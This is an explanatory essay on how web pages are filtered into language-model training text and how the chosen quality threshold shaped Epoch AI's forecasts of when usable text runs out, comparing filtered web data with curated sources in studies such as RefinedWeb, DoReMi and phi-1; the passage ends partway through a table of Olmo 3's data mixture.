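# Quality thresholds and the definition of usable training text

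## How web pages become training text

How much public text is left for training language models depends on which text counts as worth training on. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large amount of existing text, most of it from public web pages. Some of those pages are encyclopaedia articles or court judgments, but others are shop listings, cookie notices, spam, or copies of pages on other sites. Developers discard much of this before training starts, and they disagree about how much to discard. Forecasters who count only careful prose will expect developers to run short years earlier than those who count every public word. The best-known forecasts come from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) replaced the date they had forecast in 2022,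 partly because they had changed their view of which text is good enough.

The sorting happens in a pipeline, a series of programs that each take in a set of documents and pass on a smaller or cleaner set. Companies tend to keep their pipelines secret, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), so most public knowledge of how to build them comes from open projects such as FineWeb.

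Two hypothetical web pages are being processed into training text. One is an article on a hobbyist's website about how a canal lock works, with a title, two subheadings and fourteen paragraphs, totaling about 900 words. The other is a shop's listing of twenty garden hoses.

### From the crawl to a training set

A crawler is a program that visits web addresses, saves their contents and follows the links to further pages. Most open training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation of the same name has gathered since 2008. It adds a new crawl about once a month, and Common Crawl reported 2.16 billion pages in the one for October 2026. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may not fetch, and it gives priority to addresses near the well-linked core of the web. Pages that few others link to are therefore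 less likely to be included, so some selection happens before anyone assesses quality.

The crawler saves HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page. An extraction program strips out the code and tries to keep the main text without the menus, adverts and footers around it. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues extracted their own text from the HTML because Common Crawl's version still contained too many menus and too much boilerplate (wording repeated across a site's pages). At about this stage, most pipelines also drop any address on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. The lock article comes out as its title, subheadings and paragraphs. The hose listing comes out as twenty product names, twenty prices, twenty copies of "Add to basket" and two sentences about delivery.

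Next, a small program estimates which language each document is in. The FineWeb pipeline keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65 out of 1. Both invented pages pass easily. A Portuguese translation of the lock article would fail, however good it was, because the developers were building an English training set.

The program then looks for duplicates, which accumulate partly because the crawler revisits the same addresses. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Exact copies are easy to find because the program computes a short fingerprint from each document's text, and identical texts have identical fingerprints.

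Near-copies, such as a boating club's repost of the lock article under its own header, need a looser test. The usual method, MinHash, breaks every page into overlapping runs of a few words and computes many fingerprints from those runs. The probability that any one fingerprint matches between two pages equals the share of runs they have in common. Penedo and colleagues use runs of five words and 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and treat two pages as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction s of their runs, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for pages that share three quarters of their runs and about 5% for pages that share half. The club's version is nearly all shared text, so the program almost certainly detects it and keeps one of the two pages.

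The method can miss pages built from the same template. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of salary calculators, one for each state, that share a structure and purpose but differ enough in their words and figures to go undetected. The text that remains after this stage is the pipeline's supply of unique tokens, the units that models read.

Most of the selection for quality, as a reader would understand it, happens in the last two of the six stages. People usually call these stages a quality filter, meaning a rule or a model that keeps some documents and discards others according to a judgement of quality. The filter's threshold is the score or rule that separates the documents it keeps from those it discards.

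Rule-based filters measure things that a program can count. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, discard a page if any of the following holds:

- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10% of its characters sit in repeated lines;
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

The lock article has seventeen lines, one for each paragraph and heading. Fourteen end in a full stop (82%), three are short (18%), and none repeats, so the article stays. The hose listing has sixty-two lines, of which two end in punctuation (3%) and sixty are short (97%), and the repeated line "Add to basket" makes up about a quarter of its characters. The listing fails all three tests, though failing one would be enough to remove it.

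Rules of this kind take little compute, but they are crude. A rule that removes pages with too few letters, which developers wrote to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of equations, so Li and colleagues exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The rules can just as easily keep poor text. If the shop had described its hoses in six flowing paragraphs of sales talk, every count would have been within the limits.

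A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) uses one to catch text that is well formed but has little to teach. Developers usually build a classifier by training it to tell documents they consider good from ordinary ones. It then scores every page by how closely it resembles the good set. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used about 400,000 examples. Half were a random sample of web text, and the other half came from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The highest-scoring tenth of documents was kept.

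FineWeb's second, smaller training set uses a different filter. A large language model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small model trained to imitate those scores then rated every page. Only pages scoring 3 or higher were kept. The lock article might score 4. A chatty diary of a canal holiday, though readable and written by a person, might score 2 and be excluded. It would be kept if the threshold were 2. Nothing in the diary shows which threshold is right, and the choice greatly affects how much of the web is kept.

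Pipelines differ in the order of their steps as well as in strictness. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies most of its rules first, then checks the language, then removes duplicates. Its quality classifier sorts the pages in each topic into twenty bands, so the developers can decide afterwards how much to draw from each.

### What training does with the text

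Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A token is a word or part of one, on average about 0.8 of an English word, so the lock article comes to roughly 1,100 tokens. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Later stages train the model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks, and they use far less text.

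The model's average error at this task is its loss, and lower is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. A model trained for four epochs on a set of 1 trillion tokens processes 4 trillion tokens in total.

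Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not quite what its users care about, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. MMLU, one of the most common benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. In practice, researchers also use benchmarks to define text quality. They train identical models on equal amounts of text from two different pipelines, compare the scores, and call the text that produced the better model higher in quality. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that no more fundamental measure of quality is generally accepted.

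Researchers measure the computing work of training, usually called "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens needs 6 × 7 billion × 140 billion, or about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Larger training runs need more text, but the amount of text grows more slowly than the compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter, now known as the Chinchilla rule after their model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the rule and upheld it. If C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens,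 then C = 6ND. Substituting D/20 for N gives D = √(20C/6), so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. This square-root relation is approximate. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives it from theory, but *Skaling* (2026) fits a law in which the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, so the need for text would rise more slowly. Many developers also deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run afterwards.

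### Stock, usable share, effective stock and dataset size

A forecast covers both the need for text and the supply of it. Both are counted in trillions of tokens, so it is easy to compare numbers that measure different things. Four quantities matter, and the figures given for them here are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw stock | All public text of a given kind, before any adjustment | 100 trillion tokens |
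| Usable share | The fraction of the raw stock good enough to train on | 20%, which leaves 20 trillion tokens |
| Effective stock | Raw stock × usable share × the gain from repeated training | 60 trillion tokens, with a gain of 3 |
| Dataset size | The number of tokens in one training set | 10 trillion tokens |

The raw stock always belongs to a stated body of text, such as everything in Common Crawl or everything on the indexed web. The indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, is the larger of the two. The usable share depends on the quality threshold, and therefore on a pipeline and the people who tuned it, so it is not a property of the web in the way that the number of pages is.

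A model can still learn from text it has already trained on, so the effective stock is larger than the number of usable tokens that exist. The gain from repeated training measures how much larger. In the example the gain is 3, which means that repeating the usable text is worth as much as having three times as much fresh text. This takes more than three epochs, because a model learns less from the second pass than from the first.

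Dataset size measures how much data a developer used in one training run, which may be less than was available. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts unique data points, so extra epochs do not raise the figure. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens may have lacked the compute to use more, or may have excluded other text by setting a strict quality threshold.

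The exhaustion date is the year in which the projected size of the largest training set reaches the effective stock, so that a single training run would use all of it. Villalobos and colleagues describe the stock at that point as "fully utilized", which is more exact than "exhausted" because training does not consume text, and the next developer can use the same pages again. After that date, a larger run can no longer be given a correspondingly larger supply of text. The projection of dataset size assumes that every token is fresh, so the effective stock includes the gain from repetition. In the example, 20 trillion unique tokens can stand in for 60 trillion fresh ones.

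If training sets start at 10 trillion tokens and double every year, they will exhaust a fixed stock of 60 trillion usable tokens in about 2.6 years. That figure assumes that 20% of the total stock is usable. A forecaster whose stricter threshold accepts only 10% would count 30 trillion usable tokens and predict exhaustion one year earlier.

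## The 2022 forecast: quality judged by source

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" that developers would soon run short of text, because under the Chinchilla rule a larger model needs proportionally more of it. Epoch AI tried to estimate when this would happen. The first version of its paper appeared in October 2022, and in November Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarized it in *Will we run out of ML data?* They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 and low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

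### Text that people had already vetted

Villalobos and colleagues had no test for telling a good page from a bad one, so they looked at what the sources chosen by the makers of large training sets had in common. They concluded that the text had already passed some filter for usefulness before any developer collected it. Referees review scientific papers, editors revise encyclopaedia articles, and Reddit users vote for links they think worth reading. The researchers took this prior filtering as their working definition of high quality, which let them judge a document by where it had appeared without reading it.

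Filtered web pages also counted as a good source, because the three training sets that the forecast examined contained many of them. The first was the Pile, an open collection of 22 datasets drawn from papers, books, court opinions, code and web text (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). The second was MassiveText, a private collection that the AI company DeepMind used to train its model Gopher (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). The third was the training set of PaLM, a Google model.

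The definition suits some of this web text much better than the rest. A tenth of the Pile is OpenWebText2, for which Gao and colleagues collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Those votes are a usefulness filter in the forecast's sense. MassiveWeb, which supplies 48% of the text for Gopher, has no such filter, so nearly half of a training set that served as a model of high quality did not have to be seen by any referee, editor or voter. Rae and colleagues kept a page if it passed a series of mechanical checks, such as having between 50 and 100,000 words and containing at least two of eight common English words like "the" and "with". They deliberately avoided scoring pages by their likeness to Wikipedia or to pages linked from Reddit, because this might have removed some dialects and favoured some groups of people.

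### Why the authors kept two stocks

The 2022 forecast estimated vetted text separately on the grounds that developers of large language models commonly trained on it and that models trained on it had performed better. The experiments behind the second reason support it only in part.

Gao and colleagues trained identical models of 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 gigabytes each of the Pile, raw English text from Common Crawl, and CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The Pile model had the lowest error at 5.59, followed by the CC-100 model at 8.27 and the raw Common Crawl model at 11.75. This test favors the Pile, which includes Wikipedia among its sources, although Gao and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with the test. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the Pile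 and CC-100 models scored nearly the same, at 50.1% and 49.7% correct, while the raw Common Crawl model scored 43.8%.

The other experiment compared filtered web pages with unfiltered ones, rather than with curated text. In *GLaM*, which describes a family of Google models of the same name, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from ordinary web pages. They used it to cut about 7 trillion tokens of web text to 143 billion. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same mixture of sources, one with the filtered pages and one with the unfiltered pages. The copy trained on filtered pages did better throughout, and by a larger margin on tasks where it had to write an answer than on tasks where it had to choose one.

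This is good evidence that quality matters, but it gives little support for judging quality by source, because a small program selected all 143 billion tokens from the general web.

### How the authors reached nine trillion words

To estimate the high-quality stock, the authors counted three kinds of text and inferred the rest. They worked in words rather than tokens.

The 2022 forecast began with code. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, had archived 21 terabytes of public projects in 2020. Software Heritage, another archive, held 13 billion source files, or 65 terabytes at 5 kilobytes a file. Old versions take up much of the space in a software project, so the forecast estimated that about a quarter of the total was source code. Code has no obvious "words", so it used the same conversion as for prose, 200 billion words per terabyte. Those figures give roughly 1 to 3 trillion words.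 The paper gives a wider range, from 0.32 to 4.2 trillion.

The 2022 forecast based its count of scientific papers on an estimate that 114 million articles in English were on the web in 2014. A large index of journals had grown by about half since then, which suggested up to 170 million articles by 2022. The average length of 6,000 words came from the Pile. This put the total at between 0.6 and 1 trillion words.

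Books were the hardest source to estimate. One method started with the roughly one million books published in 1996 and applied 4% annual growth, which gave 2.6 million books a year. In the appendix, this figure is followed by the comment "But I don't trust this estimate" and by figures from other sources, which range from 500,000 to 4 million. Between 2% and 20% of those books exist in digital form. The second method was a direct count. Amazon's Kindle shop listed 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive held 20 million, so the true number was probably between 10 and 30 million. Averaging the two methods, at 100,000 words a book, gave 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words.

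The last step was to scale up, on the assumption that code, papers and books together make up 30% to 50% of high-quality text, as they do in existing training sets. The shares below are the proportions in which developers draw on each source during training. The second MassiveText row is the revised mixture used to train Chinchilla, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

| Training set | Books | Papers | Code | Together |
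|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 15.0% | 26.8% | 7.6% | 49.4% |
| MassiveText, for Gopher | 27% | no separate source | 3% | 30% |
| MassiveText, for Chinchilla | 30% | no separate source | 4% | 34% |
| GLaM | 20% | no separate source | no separate source | 20% |

The Pile sits at the top of the assumed range and MassiveText at the bottom, while GLaM falls outside it. If f is the assumed share, then

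high-quality stock = (code + papers + books) / f.

The three counts add up to between about 1.5 trillion and 7 trillion words. Dividing a total of 3.6 trillion by 40% gives the paper's central estimate of 9 trillion words. Its range is 4.6 to 17 trillion. Nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, roughly eight times what Chinchilla trained on.

### The web pages nobody counted

At a share of 40%, the three counted sources supply 3.6 of the 9 trillion words. The other 5.4 trillion are mostly web pages, with some news and Wikipedia. The forecast includes no estimate of how many such pages exist. The amount comes from the recipes, so it would have been the same if the web had held ten times as many good pages. But if libraries had scanned another ten million books, or about a trillion words, the formula would also have added 1.5 trillion words of web pages and other text.

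The calculation does make sense if developers insist on a mixture that is 40% books, papers and code, and refuse to use any text twice. The supply of books and papers then limits the whole training set to about 9 trillion words, however many web pages there are. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues described the old estimate in much this way, as a roughly even mix of web text and curated collections.

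But those proportions reflected developers' choices, not how much text existed. Rae and colleagues fixed GitHub at 3% because they wanted Gopher to learn mainly from prose, with some exposure to code. They tried seven mixtures of the main remaining sources and kept one that did well across their tests. Books and code made up 42% of the tokens in their collection but only 30% of what Gopher was trained on. The size of the Pile's web portion was also a choice. Its 227 gigabytes came from an archive that Gao and colleagues estimated to hold about 46,000 gigabytes of raw text.

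The 30% in the table covers only books and code, but MassiveText also contains papers. Four of the six websites that contribute most to MassiveWeb are academic or scientific, so papers enter it as web pages. Dividing the counts of books, code and papers by 30% therefore makes the estimated stock too large.

The forecast's count of books may well have been too low. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and the Gopher paper both used a version of MassiveText with 4 million books, but DeepMind had a larger one. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) lists 20.5 million English books with 3.4 trillion tokens, or about 2.7 trillion words. This one company's collection was about 50% larger than the forecast's highest figure for all digitised books. Replacing a mid-range 1.2 trillion words with 2.7 trillion in the formula raises the high-quality stock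 from 9 trillion to nearly 13 trillion, which is still within the published range.

### The low-quality stock was all text

For the second stock the authors built five separate models, each with its own way of estimating how much text people produce or post.

| Model | Main assumptions | Result in words |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded language | Each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and digital devices record 0.5% to 50% of them | 160,000 to 2.6 million per person per year |
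| Internet users | World population × share of people online × a constant output per user | 10,000 to 100,000 per user per year |
| Popular platforms | YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts make up 5% to 40% of everything posted | 8.9 to 110 trillion per year |
| Indexed web | Tens of billions of pages with 500 to 50,000 words each | 10 to 1,000 trillion in all |
| Common Crawl | About half of each monthly crawl is new | 8.3 to 44 trillion per year |

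The yearly figures add up to a stock of between 69 trillion and 71,000 trillion words, according to the models combined. Much of this thousandfold range comes from guesses that would be hard to improve, such as the fraction of human speech that passes through a phone or a computer.

The paper's "low-quality" stock is an estimate of all text, because none of the five models behind it removes good text. The indexed web includes news sites, Wikipedia and many scientific papers, and the count of blog posts includes careful and careless writing alike. The high-quality stock is therefore part of the low-quality stock, apart from some material, such as scanned books, that search engines may not list. The November 2022 summary is clearer, since it calls the larger figure the total stock and presents the high-quality estimate as an addition to the analysis. The paper also contains a confusing table,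 which lists the five models under a caption about high-quality data.

Adding the two stocks together therefore counts the good text twice. The nine trillion words of good text would be 13% of the lowest estimate of the total and about 0.01% of the highest, so the 2022 figures barely narrow down what fraction of the world's text was worth training on.

### The dates

The 2022 forecast uses two projections of how fast training sets would grow. The historical projection extends their past growth. The paper cautions that this may be too fast, because it reflects an unusually rapid rise in computing power over the previous decade. The compute projection starts from a forecast of how much compute developers will have and uses the Chinchilla rule to calculate how much text they would want. The table gives the median year for each combination, with a 90% interval. Decimals are fractions of a year,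 so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024.

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The two stocks run out about eight years apart on the historical projection and sixteen on the compute projection, which grows more slowly and so takes longer to cover the difference in size between them. The choice of projection hardly matters for high-quality text, because training sets were already so close to 9 trillion words that any plausible growth would reach that size within a few years.

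The intervals for high-quality text look narrow given how rough the underlying counts are. They cover uncertainty within the model, including the range from 4.6 to 17 trillion words, but not the possibility that developers would change what they train on. They also leave out repetition, which entered the forecast only in 2024.

The predicted date for running out of high-quality text has been stated in several ways. The summary gives "before 2026" and the paper's conclusion gives "by 2026", both of which describe the late end of the interval. In 2024 the authors gave their old prediction as 2024, which is the median. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported that it could happen "as soon as 2026", which presents the latest likely date as the earliest. For low-quality language data, the paper's conclusion gives 2030 to 2040, while the summary gives 2030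 to 2050, which fits the table better.

### Hard cases

An engineer who has repaired canal locks for thirty years might explain on her own blog how the gates fail, without an editor ever reading the post. Under the 2022 definition, her post would count as high-quality text if a few hundred Reddit users voted for a link to it, but the same post would not count if nobody linked to it.

A lecture transcript is harder to classify because the two parts of the definition lead to different results. A university chose the lecturer, but no one reviewed what she said, so the transcript has not clearly passed a usefulness filter. The stock estimates include speech on YouTube only in the model of popular platforms, as low-quality data. However, the forecast's list of good sources was based on what dataset makers used, and the Pile includes captions that people wrote for YouTube videos, partly for their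 educational content. It also includes chat logs from a software help channel and the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. GLaM drew 28% of its training text from social media conversations.

By contrast, a 6,000-word journal article that passed peer review counts in full, even if it has a tiny sample, a muddled argument and paragraphs copied from the authors' previous paper. The forecast doesn't discount its estimate of 170 million papers for weak journals, or its estimate of books for the worst titles in the Kindle shop.

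Press coverage made the distinction even less clear. The Week quotes MIT Technology Review as saying that the boundary between the two categories "can be fuzzy" and repeats its description of high-quality text as better written and often produced by professionals. That description concerns prose style and would exclude most computer code, which was one of the three things the 2022 estimate counted.

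Defining quality by source is much more likely to underestimate the supply of good text than to overestimate it, because the unvetted sources are far larger than the vetted ones. Even if a third of all papers were worthless, removing them would cut the counted total by only about 0.3 trillion words. By contrast, all text comes to about 2,200 trillion words near the middle of the paper's range. If only 1% of it were good, that would be 22 trillion words, more than twice the whole high-quality stock.

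### The authors' own doubts

Villalobos and colleagues warned that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources with automatic measures of quality, which would make the high-quality stock larger than they had estimated. They also noted that developers could accept somewhat worse text in order to have more of it. All their dates assume that trends in the use and production of data will continue and that no major advance will let models learn more from less data, and they described these assumptions as unrealistic. Members of Epoch AI's team put the probability that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20% on average.

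The forecasters had some reason not to build automatic filtering into their estimate, because filters of the time could make training data worse. When Gao and colleagues tested their three models on a sample of the whole Pile, the one trained on raw Common Crawl did better than the one trained on CC-100, even though CC-100 had been through a quality filter. They suspected that the filter, which scored pages with a model trained on Wikipedia, had left too little variety by removing pages that were either too unlike Wikipedia or too similar to it.

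Other results from 2021 suggested otherwise. The GLaM classifier had extracted useful training text from ordinary web pages. Rae and colleagues had compared MassiveWeb, a collection of pages that had passed a few mechanical checks, with OpenWebText, an earlier collection of pages that Reddit users had voted for. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 5 gigabytes of each, and the MassiveWeb model had the lower loss on all three of their tests. The models and samples were small, and Epoch AI gave up the split only after larger comparisons in 2023 persuaded it to.

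## Filtered web text against curated collections

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast assumed that developers would keep mixing web pages with books, papers and code. In June 2023, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues) described a training set drawn entirely from Common Crawl's web pages and reported that it produced better models than the Pile did. Researchers built the set for Falcon, a family of language models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

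### Training on web pages alone

RefinedWeb has about 5 trillion tokens of English. The team cleaned it with rules, mostly borrowed from MassiveWeb, and removed duplicates unusually strictly, but used no quality classifier. They also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv (a site for scientific papers), GitHub, Reddit and other sites used in the Pile, so that well-known curated sources in the crawl could not explain the result.

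The main experiment compared seven training sets. For each one, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and a model with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, roughly the amounts the Chinchilla rule recommends. The scores below are average accuracy on six tasks, such as picking the most likely ending for a short passage. C4 and OSCAR are older public collections of web pages.

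| Training set | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| OSCAR, 2021 version | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| RefinedWeb before removing duplicates | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering or removing duplicates | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| OSCAR, 2022 version | 52.7% | 55.9% |

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a later report on the same project, gives the standard deviation of these scores as 0.69 points. RefinedWeb's leads of 2.8 and 1.9 points over the Pile are probably real, but its lead over C4 could easily be due to chance. Even the nearly raw web pages scored within a point of the Pile.

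Part of the Pile's deficit came from how it was cleaned rather than from its sources. When Penedo and colleagues applied their own filters and duplicate removal to the Pile, they discarded 66% of it, and the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, only one point below RefinedWeb. This suggests that web text and curated text are about equally useful after the same cleaning, more than it suggests that web text is superior.

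The team then trained models of 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. These beat published models trained on the Pile and matched models of similar size from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which were trained on a private mixture of web pages and curated text. The smaller RefinedWeb model also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter control that the team trained on the Pile. The team did not train a Pile control at 7.5 billion parameters.

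*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* followed up by testing whether replacing some of the web text with curated text would help. The researchers swapped in books, technical writing or online conversations, one category at a time, at shares from 1% to 100%. No share of any category raised the average score significantly. Scores fell when books or technical text made up more than half of the mixture, and the researchers attributed this to a loss of variety.

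### Changing the proportions of the Pile

Epoch AI also relied on an experiment that kept the Pile's sources and changed how much a model drew from each. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, wanted to set these proportions automatically. They began by training a reference model of 280 million parameters on the Pile's usual mixture. They then trained another model of the same size and kept adjusting its mixture according to the excess loss on each source:

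excess loss = loss of the new model − loss of the reference model.

A high value meant that the reference model had learned something from the source that the new model had not, so the method raised that source's share. Text that both models predicted easily, or that neither could predict, got little weight. The average shares over the whole run became the training mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

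The recipe raised the Pile's Common Crawl portion from 11% to 61%. It cut arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4% and the largest collection of books from 6.8% to 2.2%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose from 20.0% to 26.6%, and the model took 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy that a model trained on the usual mixture reached after 200,000. Its loss was also lower than that model's on all 22 sources, including those it saw much less of.

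This result supports general web text less than it appears to, because the method changed every share at once and the gain can't be attributed to the web pages alone. When Xie and colleagues used small models of 1 billion parameters to set the recipe, the Common Crawl share hardly changed, and most of the increase went to OpenWebText2, which contains pages vetted by Reddit users. Accuracy with that recipe was 22.4%. On the data behind GLaM, the method produced a mix with 51% filtered web pages, but still included 17% books and 22% conversations.

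Villalobos and colleagues cite the work as showing that a web share of 40–70% improved performance substantially. Counting OpenWebText2 with Common Crawl puts the web share roughly in that range, at 45% for the larger of the small models and 71% for the smaller ones, compared with 24% in the usual mixture.

### The argument for a larger stock

Put as an argument, the change of mind at Epoch AI goes like this:

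1. The better text is whichever trains the better model.
2. By that test, carefully filtered web text matches or beats curated collections.
3. Filtered web text is far more abundant than curated text.
4. The stock of high-quality text is therefore much larger than the 2022 forecast supposed.

Villalobos and colleagues attribute a fivefold increase in their estimate of high-quality text to this reasoning.

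Quality can be measured by the performance of the resulting model, but the result depends on the task. In a side experiment, Penedo and colleagues compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on RefinedWeb and the Pile. The RefinedWeb model averaged 47.1% on three language tasks, against 43.7% for the Pile model. But the Pile model was better at predicting text from the Pile itself, with a loss of 0.88 bits per byte against 1.05. Someone who wanted a model to work with papers, patents and court opinions might reasonably have preferred the Pile.

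Whether curated text helps also depends on the rest of the training set. DataComp-LM, by Li and colleagues, reports the effect of replacing a third of a model's web text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The main score rose by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 and by 1.4 when it was RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 when it was the team's own, more strictly filtered set. Curated text was worth adding to the web collections of 2022, so the old forecast was fair for its time. The forecasters did not anticipate how much filtering would improve, though they had raised the possibility.

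There is less reason to doubt that filtered web text can match curated text at larger scales than there was in 2023, when the controlled comparisons stopped at 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, over 90% of them from a filtered web set, and it scored 57.1 on their main measure. Meta's Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 57.6.

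The rest of that training set, however, was code and mathematics, and models trained only on its web text did worse on both subjects. The Falcon researchers had already warned that general web crawls contain very little code, that their own tests covered only everyday language, and that highly technical tasks might well need specialist text. Their tests also used short passages, so they could not measure whether books help a model follow a long argument. They suspected that conversations held up best in the substitution experiment partly because people asking and answering questions resemble the tests. So the parity is an average over tasks that suited web text fairly well, and it does not carry over to programming or mathematics.

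The categories "web" and "curated" also overlap. The most common sites in RefinedWeb include CNN, the New York Times and the scientific publishers Springer and BioMed Central. Editors and referees had vetted much of that text in the sense that the 2022 forecast required. The experiments show that developers can do without separate collections of vetted text, which is enough for the forecast, but vetting may still be useful.

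The claim about abundance is the safest of the four. RefinedWeb is about fifteen times the size of the Pile, and its makers built it without negotiating for any archives. But web text is not abundant in every subject. *Olmo 3* reports collecting 8.14 trillion tokens of general web text but only 34 billion from FineMath, a selection of the better mathematical pages from Common Crawl. That is less than half a percent as much.

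The conclusion therefore holds for general English prose, which makes up most of the text in a forecast of the whole web. For code, mathematics and specialist knowledge, the 2023 experiments give little reason to think the supply was larger than people had believed.

### The case for textbooks

In the same month as the RefinedWeb paper, a Microsoft team published a result that seemed to contradict it. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that a model learns best from text that, like a good textbook, is clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced. Most public code has none of these qualities. Much of it sets up buttons or defines constants, and the interesting parts tend to be in long, unexplained functions.

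The phi-1 model writes short Python programs. To select its training text, its developers used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to a beginner. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to cut 35 billion tokens of public code and programming answers to 6 billion. They then added just under 1 billion tokens of textbook text written by GPT-3.5. They trained the model on this material for about eight passes, and finally on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

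On HumanEval, a test in which a model writes simple functions from a description, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems. StarCoder, a model with twelve times as many parameters and a training set of a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%. If this held for language in general, the size of the web would hardly matter, because developers would need only a small amount of excellent text and could generate much of it with other models.

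There are reasons to doubt that the phi-1 result generalises that far. Before training on the exercises, phi-1 scored 29% on HumanEval, so the exercises account for nearly half of its final score, and they have the same format as the test. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for problems too similar to those in HumanEval, but practising the task still gives phi-1 an advantage over models that never did. Basic Python is also a small subject that a few shelves of textbooks can cover, whereas a general model needs facts scattered across millions of pages, and no textbook contains most of them. GPT-3.5 could write the textbooks used to train phi-1 only because it had already learned from a great deal of ordinary text.

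The filtering result is stronger evidence because it involves no synthetic text. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2%, even after about 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on only the filtered sixth reached 17.7% in well under half as many steps.

The Microsoft and Falcon teams agreed on the point that mattered to Epoch AI. The Microsoft researchers found their good text in a huge, unvetted collection of public code by judging each sample on its contents. They disagreed with the Falcon team about how much of such a collection was worth keeping.

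### Curated sources in current training sets

Even the Falcon team did not train its main models on web pages alone. The final mixture was 84% web text and 16% books, conversations, code and technical writing. Developers who publish their training recipes still use similar mixtures. The table shows how much text *Olmo 3* had available from each source and how much it used in the main stage of training.

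| Source | Available (billion tokens) | Used (billion tokens) | Average uses of each token | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 3.0 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 | 0.9% |
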